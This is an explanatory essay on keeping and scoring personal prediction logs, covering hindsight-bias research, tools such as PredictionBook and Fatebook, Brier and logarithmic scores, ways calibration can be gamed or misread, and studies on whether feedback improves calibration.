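# Prediction logging: recording and scoring one's own forecasts

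## What is a prediction log, and how is one kept?

A prediction log is a written record of what someone expects to happen, with a probability and a date for each forecast, which they later check against events. People log forecasts about elections, prices, the plots of unreleased films, and whether they will finish a piece of work by Friday. The practice spread around 2009 on LessWrong, the online forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to find and correct the systematic errors in their own thinking. Since then, people have kept their logs on a few small websites and in private spreadsheets.

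A complete entry in a prediction log has a statement, a date, a probability and a result. For example, on 12 April 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave a 5% chance that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would win the Hugo Award for Best Novel between 2013 and 2017. The deadline was 5 September 2017, and the book did not win. Gwern's *Prediction Markets*, an essay on years of betting and forecasting, lists this prediction among personal bets, with $100 of Gwern's money against $5 of Yudkowsky's. A log entry does not need to include a bet.

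Whether 5% was the right number can't be judged from one entry, because the result would most likely have been the same if the right number had been 1% or 20%. With many entries, a forecaster can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the things given 70% happen, and about five out of a hundred entries at 5% come true. If twenty of those hundred come true, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning the stated probabilities are more extreme than the results justify. If 90% of the 70% entries come true, the forecaster is underconfident and could have said 90%.

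Calibration measures whether people know how much they don't know. So, as Gwern points out, a person who knows nothing about a subject can be perfectly calibrated on it by flipping a coin between two possible answers and claiming 50% confidence.

### Why memory is no substitute

In principle a forecaster could do all this checking from memory. A study from 1972 gives a good idea of how that would go.

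Before President Nixon visited Peking and, a few months later, Moscow, psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked Israeli students to predict what would happen. Each student received a list of fifteen possible outcomes for a trip and gave each one a probability from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. According to *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), nobody told the students that there would be a second round.

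The follow-up came two weeks later for some students and months later for others. They got the same list in a different order and were asked to repeat the numbers they had given before. Anyone who had forgotten a number was told to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. Then, in a last questionnaire, the students reported which events they believed had happened.

About three quarters of the students remembered, on balance, having given higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. This is hindsight bias: once people know an outcome, they tend to remember having expected it more than they did. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, credit the Nixon study, along with another by Fischhoff, with launching research on the subject. The shift was not small. For events believed to have happened, the line that Fischhoff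 and Beyth fitted to the typical recollections is

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability,

in percentage points. Put in 10% and you get about 58%. A student who had thought something a long shot would typically remember having thought it a bit more likely than not. (Some of the medians behind that line rest on five judgments or fewer, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

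The effect was much weaker for things that had *not* happened. Only 57% of the students remembered lower probabilities than they had given, which is within the range of chance, and in one class most remembered higher ones. For events that did happen, the bias seemed to become more common with time. It appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three months or more, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

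The students' original forecasts were pretty well calibrated, except at the bottom of the scale. As far as the students knew, a tenth of the events they had given a 0% chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given 5%. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than 30% had happened. So a student who checked the forecasts from memory would have found nothing wrong with the low probabilities, where the original forecasts were worst.

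Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could affect a forecaster. Suppose you gave an event 30%, it happened, and you now remember having said 50%. You conclude that you more or less saw it coming and resolve to be readier for 50% events, so the next 30% event surprises you again. They say this last part is speculation, since the experiment measured memory and didn't test whether anyone's later forecasts suffered. It still seems a reasonable guess, because you can't correct an error that you don't remember making.

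Stating a probability out loud apparently offers little protection against hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked people who had never made a forecast to reconstruct what they would have said before the trips, and their answers were biased in the same direction and to about the same degree as those of the students who had. The forecaster has to write the number down before the outcome is known and look it up afterward. Yudkowsky draws the same rule in the essay *Hindsight bias*, which introduced this research to LessWrong readers. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the Nixon study for a professional audience and remarks that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

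### Writing an entry

Gwern divides a prediction into a specification, a due date and a probability. The specification is the hard part, because most beliefs are too vague to be proved wrong, and even those that seem concrete are difficult to state precisely.

Gwern tests a prediction's wording by imagining a hostile judge, someone much like the forecaster but raised in the opposite sort of household, with each suspicious of the other's motives. The wording is good enough if this judge would look ridiculous, even among friends, for disputing the result. "Obama will be the next President" passes. "The globe will warm by 1°F" fails because it doesn't specify where the warming is measured, by when, or whether 0.9° counts. Gwern rewords it to say that average global temperatures will have risen by at least 1.0°F according to the next report of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. This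 names a source, and the report's publication sets a date. Published forecasts often fail the test. Before the downgrade of American government debt in 2011, pundits argued furiously about whether it would happen, but Gwern could not tell whether they meant a downgrade by one rating agency, most of them or all.

The due date is usually easy to set. For an open-ended prediction about a person, such as that they will win a Nobel Prize, Gwern bases the date on the person's life expectancy.

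The next step is to assign a probability, and the advice is to start with the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. Gwern gives the example of a prediction, with nine years to run, that a level-7 nuclear accident, the most severe grade, would occur by the end of 2020. Chernobyl and Fukushima were the only level-7 accidents in more than forty years, or roughly one every twenty. If each year carries an independent 1-in-20 chance, the probability of at least one accident in nine years is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Gwern puts it at about 40%. A gut answer might have been 50% or 60%, given the nine-year span and how recent the 2011 Fukushima disaster was.

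The forecaster then adjusts this starting estimate. It goes down because operators had improved safety after Fukushima and were closing old plants, and up because the remaining plants were ageing and the climate was warming. No such accident happened by the end of 2020, so the forecaster marks the entry as not having come true.

One past frequency is rarely enough, because it depends on the window one picks. For a North Korean nuclear test within the year, Gwern would ask how often the country had tested in the past year, the past ten and the past twenty, and how often nuclear powers test at all. Several other checks help with the adjusting:

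- *What would have to be true already?* Gwern gave 3% to the prediction that someone would have lived to 130 by 2025, then noticed that such a person would have to be 116 in 2011. The oldest living person was 115. The right answer was zero.
- *How many things have to go right?* One PredictionBook user gave 80% to a story in which Obama wins re-election, Hillary Clinton brokers a two-state peace in the Middle East, and this wins her the presidency in 2016. Gwern counts six separate events in it. Even at 80% for each, given the ones before, the whole story comes to 26%. The method can be abused, since anything looks impossible once it has been chopped into enough steps.
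- *Has someone split up one side of the question?* Give 15% to an Israeli air attack on Iran, 5% to covert operations and 15% to an American attack, and you have reached 35% for an attack of some kind without ever considering the many ways in which nothing happens.
- *Do I want this to be true?*

A line giving the reasons for the forecast is worth adding to the entry. Gwern cites a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues in which writing down reasons reduced hindsight bias, and found that even a tweet-length comment helped.

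When the date arrives, the keeper resolves the entry by marking it true, false or too ambiguous to judge. Careful wording makes this quick but doesn't prevent every problem. Gwern also forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Gwern lost $200 of play money on a question that, in Gwern's view, the organisers had settled wrongly. In the same season, Gwern entered the wrong bet by mistake, predicting that Robert Mugabe would fall from office within a month when the intended bet was that he would not. In a private log, the forecaster is usually also the judge, which causes other problems.

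### PredictionBook, Fatebook and the spreadsheet

The first tool built for this community was PredictionBook, a website where users entered a statement, a date and a probability and could track their calibration over time. Yudkowsky (2009) announced it on LessWrong on 14 October 2009 in *Track your calibration*. He warned that it is hard to think of good short-term predictions and to keep going when the results are discouraging, "as they probably will be." Both difficulties have persisted. He hoped that people would keep at it by challenging one another.

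Gwern joined PredictionBook in July 2010, became its principal user, and at one count had entered more than 1,600 of its roughly 4,250 predictions. Gwern copied many of them from public wagers, lists of expected technology, and forum comments, partly to preserve them. WrongTomorrow, a site that registered pundits' predictions, fell behind on moderation and then disappeared without notice, but Gwern had saved some of its contents.

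PredictionBook ended more gently. A small software firm wrote it and later merged into a sister company, Bellroy, according to Bellroy's *PredictionBook* page. By 2023 Bellroy was moving away from the programming framework that the site depended on. In July of that year Adam Binks told the maintainers about a new site called Fatebook. In the discussion under his post, *Notice of related project* (2023), the head of the maintaining team replied that the team would soon lack the skills to keep PredictionBook secure, called Fatebook a "delightful successor", and urged users to try it. One early user who switched found that predictions entered as a group had lost their shared opening words, so that some consisted of only a date. The two sites' maintainers fixed that within weeks, and the PredictionBook team added a way to download everything as a plain file. Bellroy archived the code on 10 January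 2024.

Fatebook, made by the small American charity Sage, appeals mainly because it is quick to use. The user types a prediction and a probability and presses enter. Entries are private by default, and the site emails the user when one is due and calculates the scores. According to Fatebook's *About* page, it also runs inside the workplace chat program Slack and as a browser extension, and users resolve each question as YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS. The extension lets a writer add a forecast to a document without leaving it. The sample forecast in *Fatebook for Chrome*, Sage's announcement of the extension, is that OpenAI will make the most capable language model in 2026, at 80%. That forecast would be easy to dispute because it doesn't specify which test measures capability or on what date in the year the models are compared.

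So a faster tool removes only part of the work. *Fluent Cruxy Predictions*, an essay by a regular Fatebook user, argues that making predictions quicker to record is the easiest improvement, but that the most important skill is turning a question one cares about into one that can be checked.

As of 2026, Fatebook is still running but not very active. The *Fatebook* code page is open to contributions, and *Sage Future*, the charity's fundraising page, still lists it as a current project, though Fatebook's developer has said that other work now takes priority. *New unofficial Fatebook Android app* announces an app that one user spent two weeks building with an AI coding assistant, after finding the mobile site clunky and the email reminders unsatisfactory.

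A prediction log can also be kept in a spreadsheet, which is enough for many people. It needs columns for the date of writing, the statement, the deadline, the source that will settle the question, the probability, the reasons and the result. A column for the subject is also useful, since someone may be too pessimistic about money and too optimistic about friends, and a single overall score would hide both errors. Another column can hold the squared difference between the probability and the result. The average of these values is the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The file stays on its owner's computer, which helps keep forecasts about a marriage or a job private, and no company can shut it down.

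A spreadsheet has no built-in reminder when an entry falls due, so entries pile up unresolved unless the forecaster also puts the dates in a calendar. It also has no lock, so anyone can change an old 30% to 50% without leaving a visible trace. Given the Nixon study, an honest person could plausibly do this while believing they were correcting a typing error. Emailing a copy to a friend on the day of writing guards against this.

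### What the heaviest user reports

Gwern reviewed the log after more than 1,600 entries, of which 383, less than a quarter, had been judged. In a log with long-range questions, most forecasts are typically still unjudged. The lessons that follow come from one person's experience, and Gwern calls them "subjective impressions".

Some lessons from a prediction log are about calibration. Gwern was at first overconfident on predictions at 95% and above, and underconfident between 60% and 90%. Other lessons are about particular weaknesses. Gwern knew about the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own projects to finish sooner than they do, but kept committing it until the log made it obvious. A hopeful five-year forecast about a fellow LessWrong member who was trying to put his life in order failed within a month. Gwern came to trust base rates more and newspaper columnists less, and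 found it easier to give up an opinion after being wrong so often about so many things.

Gwern also reports less hindsight bias. For example, Gwern had logged a 5% chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade American debt in 2011. When the downgrade came and commentators began to explain why it meant little or had been coming all along, the log showed that at least one person had not expected it. Of the reported benefits, this one follows most directly from the Nixon study, and I am least inclined to doubt it.

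Some of Gwern's entries took seconds, but others took considerable research, and Gwern justifies the time partly by the hope that other people would learn from the results without doing the same work. Learning from a log is also slow. Short-term questions tend to be either so random that it takes hundreds of them to learn anything or so obvious that success teaches nothing, and Gwern thinks the instructive ones take a year or more to resolve.

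Someone had suggested that predicting one's own behaviour might make it easier to keep resolutions. Gwern noticed no such effect, but admits to not having tracked it carefully. Gwern also doesn't promise that logging helps anyone achieve their goals, as opposed to holding more accurate beliefs.

It is hard to say how much of the rest was due to the log, because Gwern was also reading the research on forecasting and had traded on prediction markets for years. Gwern's sharpest lesson about wishful thinking came from one of those markets in 2004, when Gwern dropped a winning position on George W. Bush shortly before the election and bet on John Kerry. Gwern's results in the Good Judgment Project offer a partial outside check. Gwern ranked 28th of 204 in the first season and 41st of 343 in the fourth, but did poorly in the second, which Gwern blames on losing interest. The first and fourth seasons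 were good results for a volunteer, but the fourth was only about as good as the first.

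## What do the scores show, and how can they mislead?

Gwern's tournament ranks came from comparison with hundreds of people who answered the same questions. Someone who keeps a private log usually has nobody to rank against, and has to judge the entries by a score and a table.

### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it to weather forecasters, who had by then argued for more than half a century about how to check their work. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as

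Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the probability stated for event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Fatebook doubles the score, as dignissimus, in *What is a good Brier score?*, points out, so always saying 50% gives 0.5 there. Anyone comparing Fatebook with a spreadsheet should halve Fatebook's number first.

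Suppose a forecaster logs 20 predictions on hard questions, such as whether a disputed bill will pass by the summer, and gives each prediction a 90% chance of coming true. Sixteen come true. Each success adds 0.01 to the sum and each failure adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (16 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.17.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which the statistician Tilmann Gneiting credits to a 1952 paper by Good. It uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

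logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

Lower is again better. The forecaster with 16 successes gets 0.54, against 0.69 for always saying 50%.

The two scores differ most on near-certain forecasts. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a failed forecast rises only slightly, from 0.81 at 90% to 0.98 at 99%. Under the logarithmic score it doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. The forecasting website Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic one, and its *Scores FAQ* gives +99.9 points as the best possible result on a yes-or-no question and −897 as the worst. The logarithmic score therefore suits someone who cares about the difference between "very likely" and "practically certain", but a single typing error can ruin a forecaster's score.

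Both scores are "strictly proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this to mean that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe, and that no other answer does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If someone believes the probability is p but writes q, then

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

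If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but writes q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change. The second is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from writing 70%, 0.25 from writing 90%, and 0.30 from writing 100%.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their lowest expected score when they write what they believe. Without the squaring, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 from writing 70% and 0.30 from writing 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest when the written forecast q equals the believed probability p.

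### The calibration table, and what it leaves out

Forecasters can't tell from a single score whether they are overconfident or underconfident, so they sort their resolved entries into probability ranges, such as 65% to 75%. In each range, they add up the stated probabilities to get the number of events they implicitly expected, then compare it with the number that happened.

In *Calibration of a thousand predictions*, Katja Grace compared four years of forecasts from her spreadsheet with what happened. The probabilities of her 45 forecasts around 40% added up to 17.28 expected events, and 18 happened. For 80 forecasts around 70%, the expected number was 54.88, and 55 came true. Across eleven probability ranges, 630 forecasts that were mostly not about her own behaviour differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.95 percentage points. This astonished her, because forecasting had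 felt like making up numbers.

The table in the running example has one row. At a stated probability of 90%, the forecaster expected 18 events to happen, but only 16 did, or 80%, which looks like overconfidence.

Like Gwern's coin-flipper, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, one forecaster might say 30% every day. Another might say 10% on 60 of the days, when it rains 6 times, and 60% on the other 40, when it rains 24 times. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster has better discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. This leads to a better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.21, where lower is better.

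When everyone in a row of the table has the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each row. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each row's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight each row by its number of entries. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all entries that came true. For the 20 hard forecasts, this gives 0.01 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.17. Most of the score comes from the uncertainty of the questions, and very little from overconfidence.

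Calibration error can mislead on its own because it is easy to game. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events that come in blocks of three: a coin flip, something certain not to happen, and something certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and ends up slightly miscalibrated because coins rarely land heads exactly half the time. A dishonest forecaster says 50% for the coin, then uses the result to decide which later forecast to falsify. After heads, they say 50% for the event that can't happen, and after tails, they say 50% for the event that must. Each block then has one success and one failure among the forecasts made at 50%, so the forecaster gets perfect calibration by lying about outcomes they knew.

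A reader of Grace's post worried about doing this without noticing. Someone whose 80% forecasts have been coming true only 60% of the time could start logging events that are 95% likely at 80%, and the share that come true would gradually return to 80%.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found that every earlier calibration measure has a related flaw: forecasters never look worse, and often look better, if they replace all their numbers with the average. Their measure removes this incentive. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off, squares the difference between the expected and actual number of events on each side, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the results over all cut-offs. Honest forecasts give the lowest expected score for a given set of questions, but people who keep a log also choose which questions to forecast.

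### Easy questions

Suppose the forecaster then adds 20 near-certain events to the log, such as the local post office opening on Monday, and gives these 90% as well. All 20 happen.

| Entries logged at 90% | Number | Came true | Frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Near-certain events | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Whole log | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.09 |

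The log now looks perfectly calibrated because the forecaster was overconfident about the bills and underconfident about the post office, and the two errors cancel. Hartline and colleagues' measure would fall from 0.01 to 0. The Brier score has almost halved, but the forecaster is no better at hard questions than before.

The improvement looks even bigger in more intuitive units. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* suggests taking the square root of the Brier score. By that conversion, a score of 0.17 is equivalent to always giving 59% to the correct outcome, and 0.09 is equivalent to always giving it 70%.

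This can happen without anyone cheating. The best Brier score a forecaster can expect is 0.25 on a coin flip but 0.09 on an event with a true probability of 10%. *A complaint about using average Brier scores* gives these two cases and adds that a forecaster would have to give the rare event more than 50% to expect a worse score than a perfect forecaster of coin flips. The complaint came from someone whose team had just installed Fatebook, and who noticed that the score discouraged them from forecasting anything highly uncertain, even though forecasts on such questions are often the most useful. Freedom to choose questions also makes the results of the Good Judgment Project harder to interpret.

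One fix is to compare the forecaster's actual score with the score they should have expected if their stated probabilities were right. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* explores this idea. The comparison works on the 20 hard questions, where 90% forecasts imply an expected score of 0.09 and the forecaster got 0.17, but it fails on the padded log, where both scores are 0.09. Anyone who always says 50% also gets a perfect result, because their expected and actual scores are both 0.25 whatever happens.

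A better defence is to choose the questions by a rule fixed in advance, for example by logging every deadline in Monday's work plan. This stops the forecaster from choosing easy questions after a bad month. The difficulty still varies, though, because some months are more predictable than others. The rule also doesn't make one person's score comparable with another's.

Separate tables for each topic also help. Fatebook's developer, who posts on LessWrong as Adam B, has added a way to see one's track record for questions with a particular tag. In the example, one table for legislation and another for local services would expose the problem. Tagging entries "hard" and "easy" would too, but a forecaster who can tell that an event is near-certain should give it 99%. If the forecaster had said 80% for the bills and 99% for the post office, the Brier score would have been 0.08, so the overall score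 is almost the same whether or not a forecaster can tell the two groups apart.

The most direct remedy is to compare people on identical questions. Fatebook calculates a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's result with those of others who answered the same question. Padding a log with easy questions then doesn't improve the score, and slightly worsens it if the others said 99%. But most entries in a personal log have only one forecaster. Where there are several, they may have seen each other's numbers, and Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* warns that copying the average forecast is enough to get a great score. Fatebook can hide other people's forecasts, which helps if everyone uses the setting.

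### Luck

Someone who gives 20 events a 90% chance each, and sees only 16 of them happen, may not be overconfident. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated person would see 16 or fewer happen about 13% of the time.

A small sample can also hide overconfidence. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time has a 21% chance of getting 18 or more out of 20 right, and so of appearing well calibrated. A sample of 100 forecasts at 90% is much more informative, because a calibrated person would get 80 or fewer right only about one time in 500. But few people have 100 resolved forecasts at a single probability, and the calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent.

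Brier scores are noisy too. Entropic Thoughts estimates that a forecaster who averages 0.21 in the long run can score 0.16 in a 30-question competition through luck alone.

Chance variation limits how finely one can divide a log. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster keeps ten topic tables, each with 20 entries at 90%. The chance that at least one table has 16 or fewer correct predictions is about 76%. The forecaster will probably find a "weak subject" that doesn't exist, and may then start correcting for it.

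In September 2026, a developer who sells an app for logging personal decisions asked LessWrong readers whether ten resolved decisions were too few for drawing a calibration chart. Ten is surely too few. The app sorts decisions into ranges ten points wide, so ten decisions can easily leave one or two in each, and the success rate in a range with a single decision can only be 0% or 100%. Even 20 entries in *one* range leave the ambiguity described above. Until there are far more, a plain count ("expected 18, got 16") is less likely to mislead the reader than a curve.

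### Grading one's own forecasts

All these calculations depend on how each forecast was judged, and in a private log the forecaster usually does the judging. Changing a few judgments can change the scores a lot. If the forecaster in the example decides that two of the four failures were too ambiguous to judge and leaves them out, the record becomes 16 out of 18, or 89%, and the Brier score drops from 0.17 to 0.10.

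Some entries deserve to be thrown out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, despite wording them very carefully. A log with a much higher rate is suspect. But one or two annulments in a set of 20 would be normal, and two are enough to make the overconfidence in the example almost disappear. It is safer to calculate the score twice, once without the voided entries and once with all of them counted as failures. If the two scores support different conclusions, the log can't show which is right.

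Entries can also be missing from the scores without anyone deleting them. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true next month, but usually can't fail until 2030. If the forecaster scores entries as they resolve, the early results will include too many events that happened. The forecaster can fix this by counting each entry only after its deadline, but the scores will then take much longer to arrive.

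Vague wording gives the forecaster the same latitude in advance. "This will probably work out" almost never counts as a failure, so a person who has begun to care about their score has a reason to write more entries like it. Wording strict enough for Gwern's hostile judge removes that latitude but can change what is being predicted. "I will still have this job in a year" is easy to check, but the person wanted to know whether taking the job was a good decision, and they could stay for a year and regret it.

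The app developer ran into this with decisions that turn out partly well. The app counts a mixed outcome as 0.5 in the Brier score but as a failure in the calibration chart, and the developer asked whether the two should agree. They should, but if a mixed outcome counts as half a success, a 50% forecast gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on it. A person who expects a mixed outcome then does best to write 50%, and the number no longer measures the chance of success. Splitting the decision into several statements that will each be plainly true or false avoids this. The developer also asks users later whether they would make the same choice again, and keeps the answer out of the calibration figures. That seems right, since regret about a choice doesn't make the forecast wrong.

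A second judge could remedy the problem of self-grading, but the developer worries that people will write different forecasts if they know someone else will read them. Judging a whole log is also a lot to ask of a friend. In Bosse and colleagues' study, an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, even with AI assistance. At that rate, a log of 200 entries would take more than 40 hours.

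AI systems can now do much of this work. Bosse and colleagues had several AI agents with web access resolve 1,499 questions about public events. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found two that were wrong and two questions that the agents should have annulled. The agents built on Gemini 3 Pro would not have annulled any questions on their own, so an agent like that is a useful check on a forecaster who annuls too many. But it can't look up whether someone enjoyed a holiday, and the forecaster has to show it the log.

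### Forecasts that change what happens

Grace's log also had 370 entries about her own behaviour. When she included them, her average error rose from 2.95 to 6.25 percentage points. She was broadly overconfident about what she would do, and she hardly ever did the things she had given about a 40% chance.

She suggests that the forecast may be partly responsible. If she gives herself less than a 50% chance of doing something, then doing it would make her wrong, which is a reason not to do it. That makes the act less likely, so she should lower the number, which strengthens the reason. She tries to find a probability that will still be right once she has written it down. She doesn't think this fully explains her results, because her forecasts below 40% were fine, and the same incentive should have spoiled those too.

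Some people use the effect on purpose. One Fatebook user assigns a high probability to finishing a task by the end of the day, then usually finishes it to protect the score. (Gwern noticed no such benefit.) This may help with getting work done, but the score then measures determination as much as forecasting skill.

A forecaster can reduce the effect by hiding the numbers until the entries fall due, as one person does with a weekly list of tasks. Hiding them works less well for a single important decision, since few people forget within a week that they gave their thesis a 30% chance. Keeping forecasts about one's own behaviour in a separate table at least stops them from distorting the others, as Grace's figures show.

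### Is calibration too easy a test?

People who bet or trade for a living tend to be unimpressed by calibration, because forecasters who choose their own events can easily do well on it. They can look for events with a 90% chance of happening, or assign 75% to equal numbers of sure things and coin flips. Beating a market price is much harder because the price already reflects what other people know. A forecaster has to know something they don't or weigh the evidence better.

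*The copier line*, a 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, a benchmark used mainly to test AI forecasters, illustrates how hard it is to beat market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse on market questions than they would have done by copying the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Two entries that other people had singled out beforehand did significantly better without the correction: Cassi, and the median forecast of a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

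The objection is fair for questions about elections or share prices. Where a market exists, a forecaster can record their own probability first, then the market price, and score both. Even a real advantage takes many questions to detect this way. If the market price implies 50% on every question and the forecaster correctly says 60%, the forecaster's Brier score will be only 0.01 better on average, and that difference will take nearly 400 independent questions to reach twice its sampling error.

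Many people want a log for personal questions, such as whether they will finish a degree or be happier after leaving a job. Nobody runs prediction markets on these questions, and people who don't check their calibration on them usually don't check their forecasts at all.

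## Does keeping score make people better calibrated?

Keeping score probably makes people slightly better calibrated, mostly by making them less confident, but nobody seems to have tested this on a personal log. A simple trial would ask half of a few hundred people to keep a prediction log for a year, then give everyone the same questions. Existing experiments test parts of the practice, usually feedback or training, on questions the researchers chose, and some last only an afternoon.

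Posts about decision journals claim that journaling improves forecasting accuracy by 19%, and they attribute the figure to a study in *Behavioral Science & Policy*. The developer of the decision-logging app, who had an incentive to confirm the figure, searched the journal's archive for the study but found only posts citing one another. The figure deserves no weight unless someone produces the study.

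### What happens when people see their results

People who keep a log get two kinds of feedback. When an entry resolves, they learn whether they were right, which psychologists call outcome feedback. When they draw up a calibration table, they learn how their confidence compared with their accuracy, which is performance feedback.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment on performance feedback, reported in *Training for calibration* (1980). Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were of each answer. After every session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going over each person's calibration graph and scores with them. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced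 the same pattern.

One careful look at the table might therefore be enough, but that look drew on 200 answers that had all resolved at once, and a personal log can take years to reach that number. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects already used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, and the two experiments trained only 24 people in total.

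Performance feedback also seems not to improve discrimination. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly by becoming less overconfident, but they got no better at telling likely winners from likely losers. Those who received feedback on their discrimination didn't improve at either. This is plausible because learning that your 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time doesn't tell you which of the next ten will fail.

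*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) provides the clearest demonstration. Stone and Opel showed 84 students who knew little about art 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then split into three groups. Students in the first group each received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, the second group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for both rounds, with overconfidence in percentage points.

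| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Brier score, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.29 → 0.27 |

Feedback cut overconfidence on the hard slides by nearly half, but the students still knew little about art. The lecture did not reduce overconfidence on those slides and made it worse on the easy ones, but it raised the share of correct answers on hard slides from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination. It also improved the Brier score more than feedback did. The feedback group's gain in that score was not reliably larger than that of the students who got no training. A student who answered 50% to every hard slide would have scored 0.25, which is better than the feedback group's score even after training.

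The largest and most recent study, unlike the experiments described so far, did not find that feedback reduces overconfidence. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another judged which of two cities had the larger population and said how confident they were. One group received no feedback. A second learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third also got a score for every answer and, after each block, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People with a more open-minded thinking style were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than anyone else.

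One possible explanation is coaching. Martin and Mandel note that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects had someone to explain their graphs to them. Stone and Opel's students had to repeat the main advice back to the experimenter and could keep their notes during the second test. By contrast, Martin and Mandel's participants got numbers, as people do from forecasting websites. If coaching is what makes feedback work, most people who keep a log are missing it, though they could replace some of it by writing down, in a sentence, what they should change based on their table.

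Chance could also be part of the explanation, since the early studies were small. But Stone and Opel had a control group, and several other teams have found similar effects, so I doubt that chance is the full explanation. The participants may also have had little overconfidence to correct.

### Better self-knowledge, or just lower numbers?

That possibility looks more serious after an experiment with Canadian intelligence analysts. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 of them before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours, and published the results in 2024. During the course, the analysts took six calibration tests and received both kinds of feedback on each. They also learned two techniques for checking a number:

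- *The equivalent bet.* Suppose you are 80% sure of an answer. Would you rather win $1,000 if the answer is right, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 with an 80% chance? If you prefer the wheel, 80% is too high. You adjust the number until you don't care which bet you get.
- *The premortem.* You assume that your answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and then revise it.

The researchers' own tests had two parts. In one, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. In the other, they marked statements comparing two cities as true or false and stated their confidence. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges, which were much too narrow, but underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Afterward, their ranges were much better, but they were more underconfident about the true-or-false statements than before.

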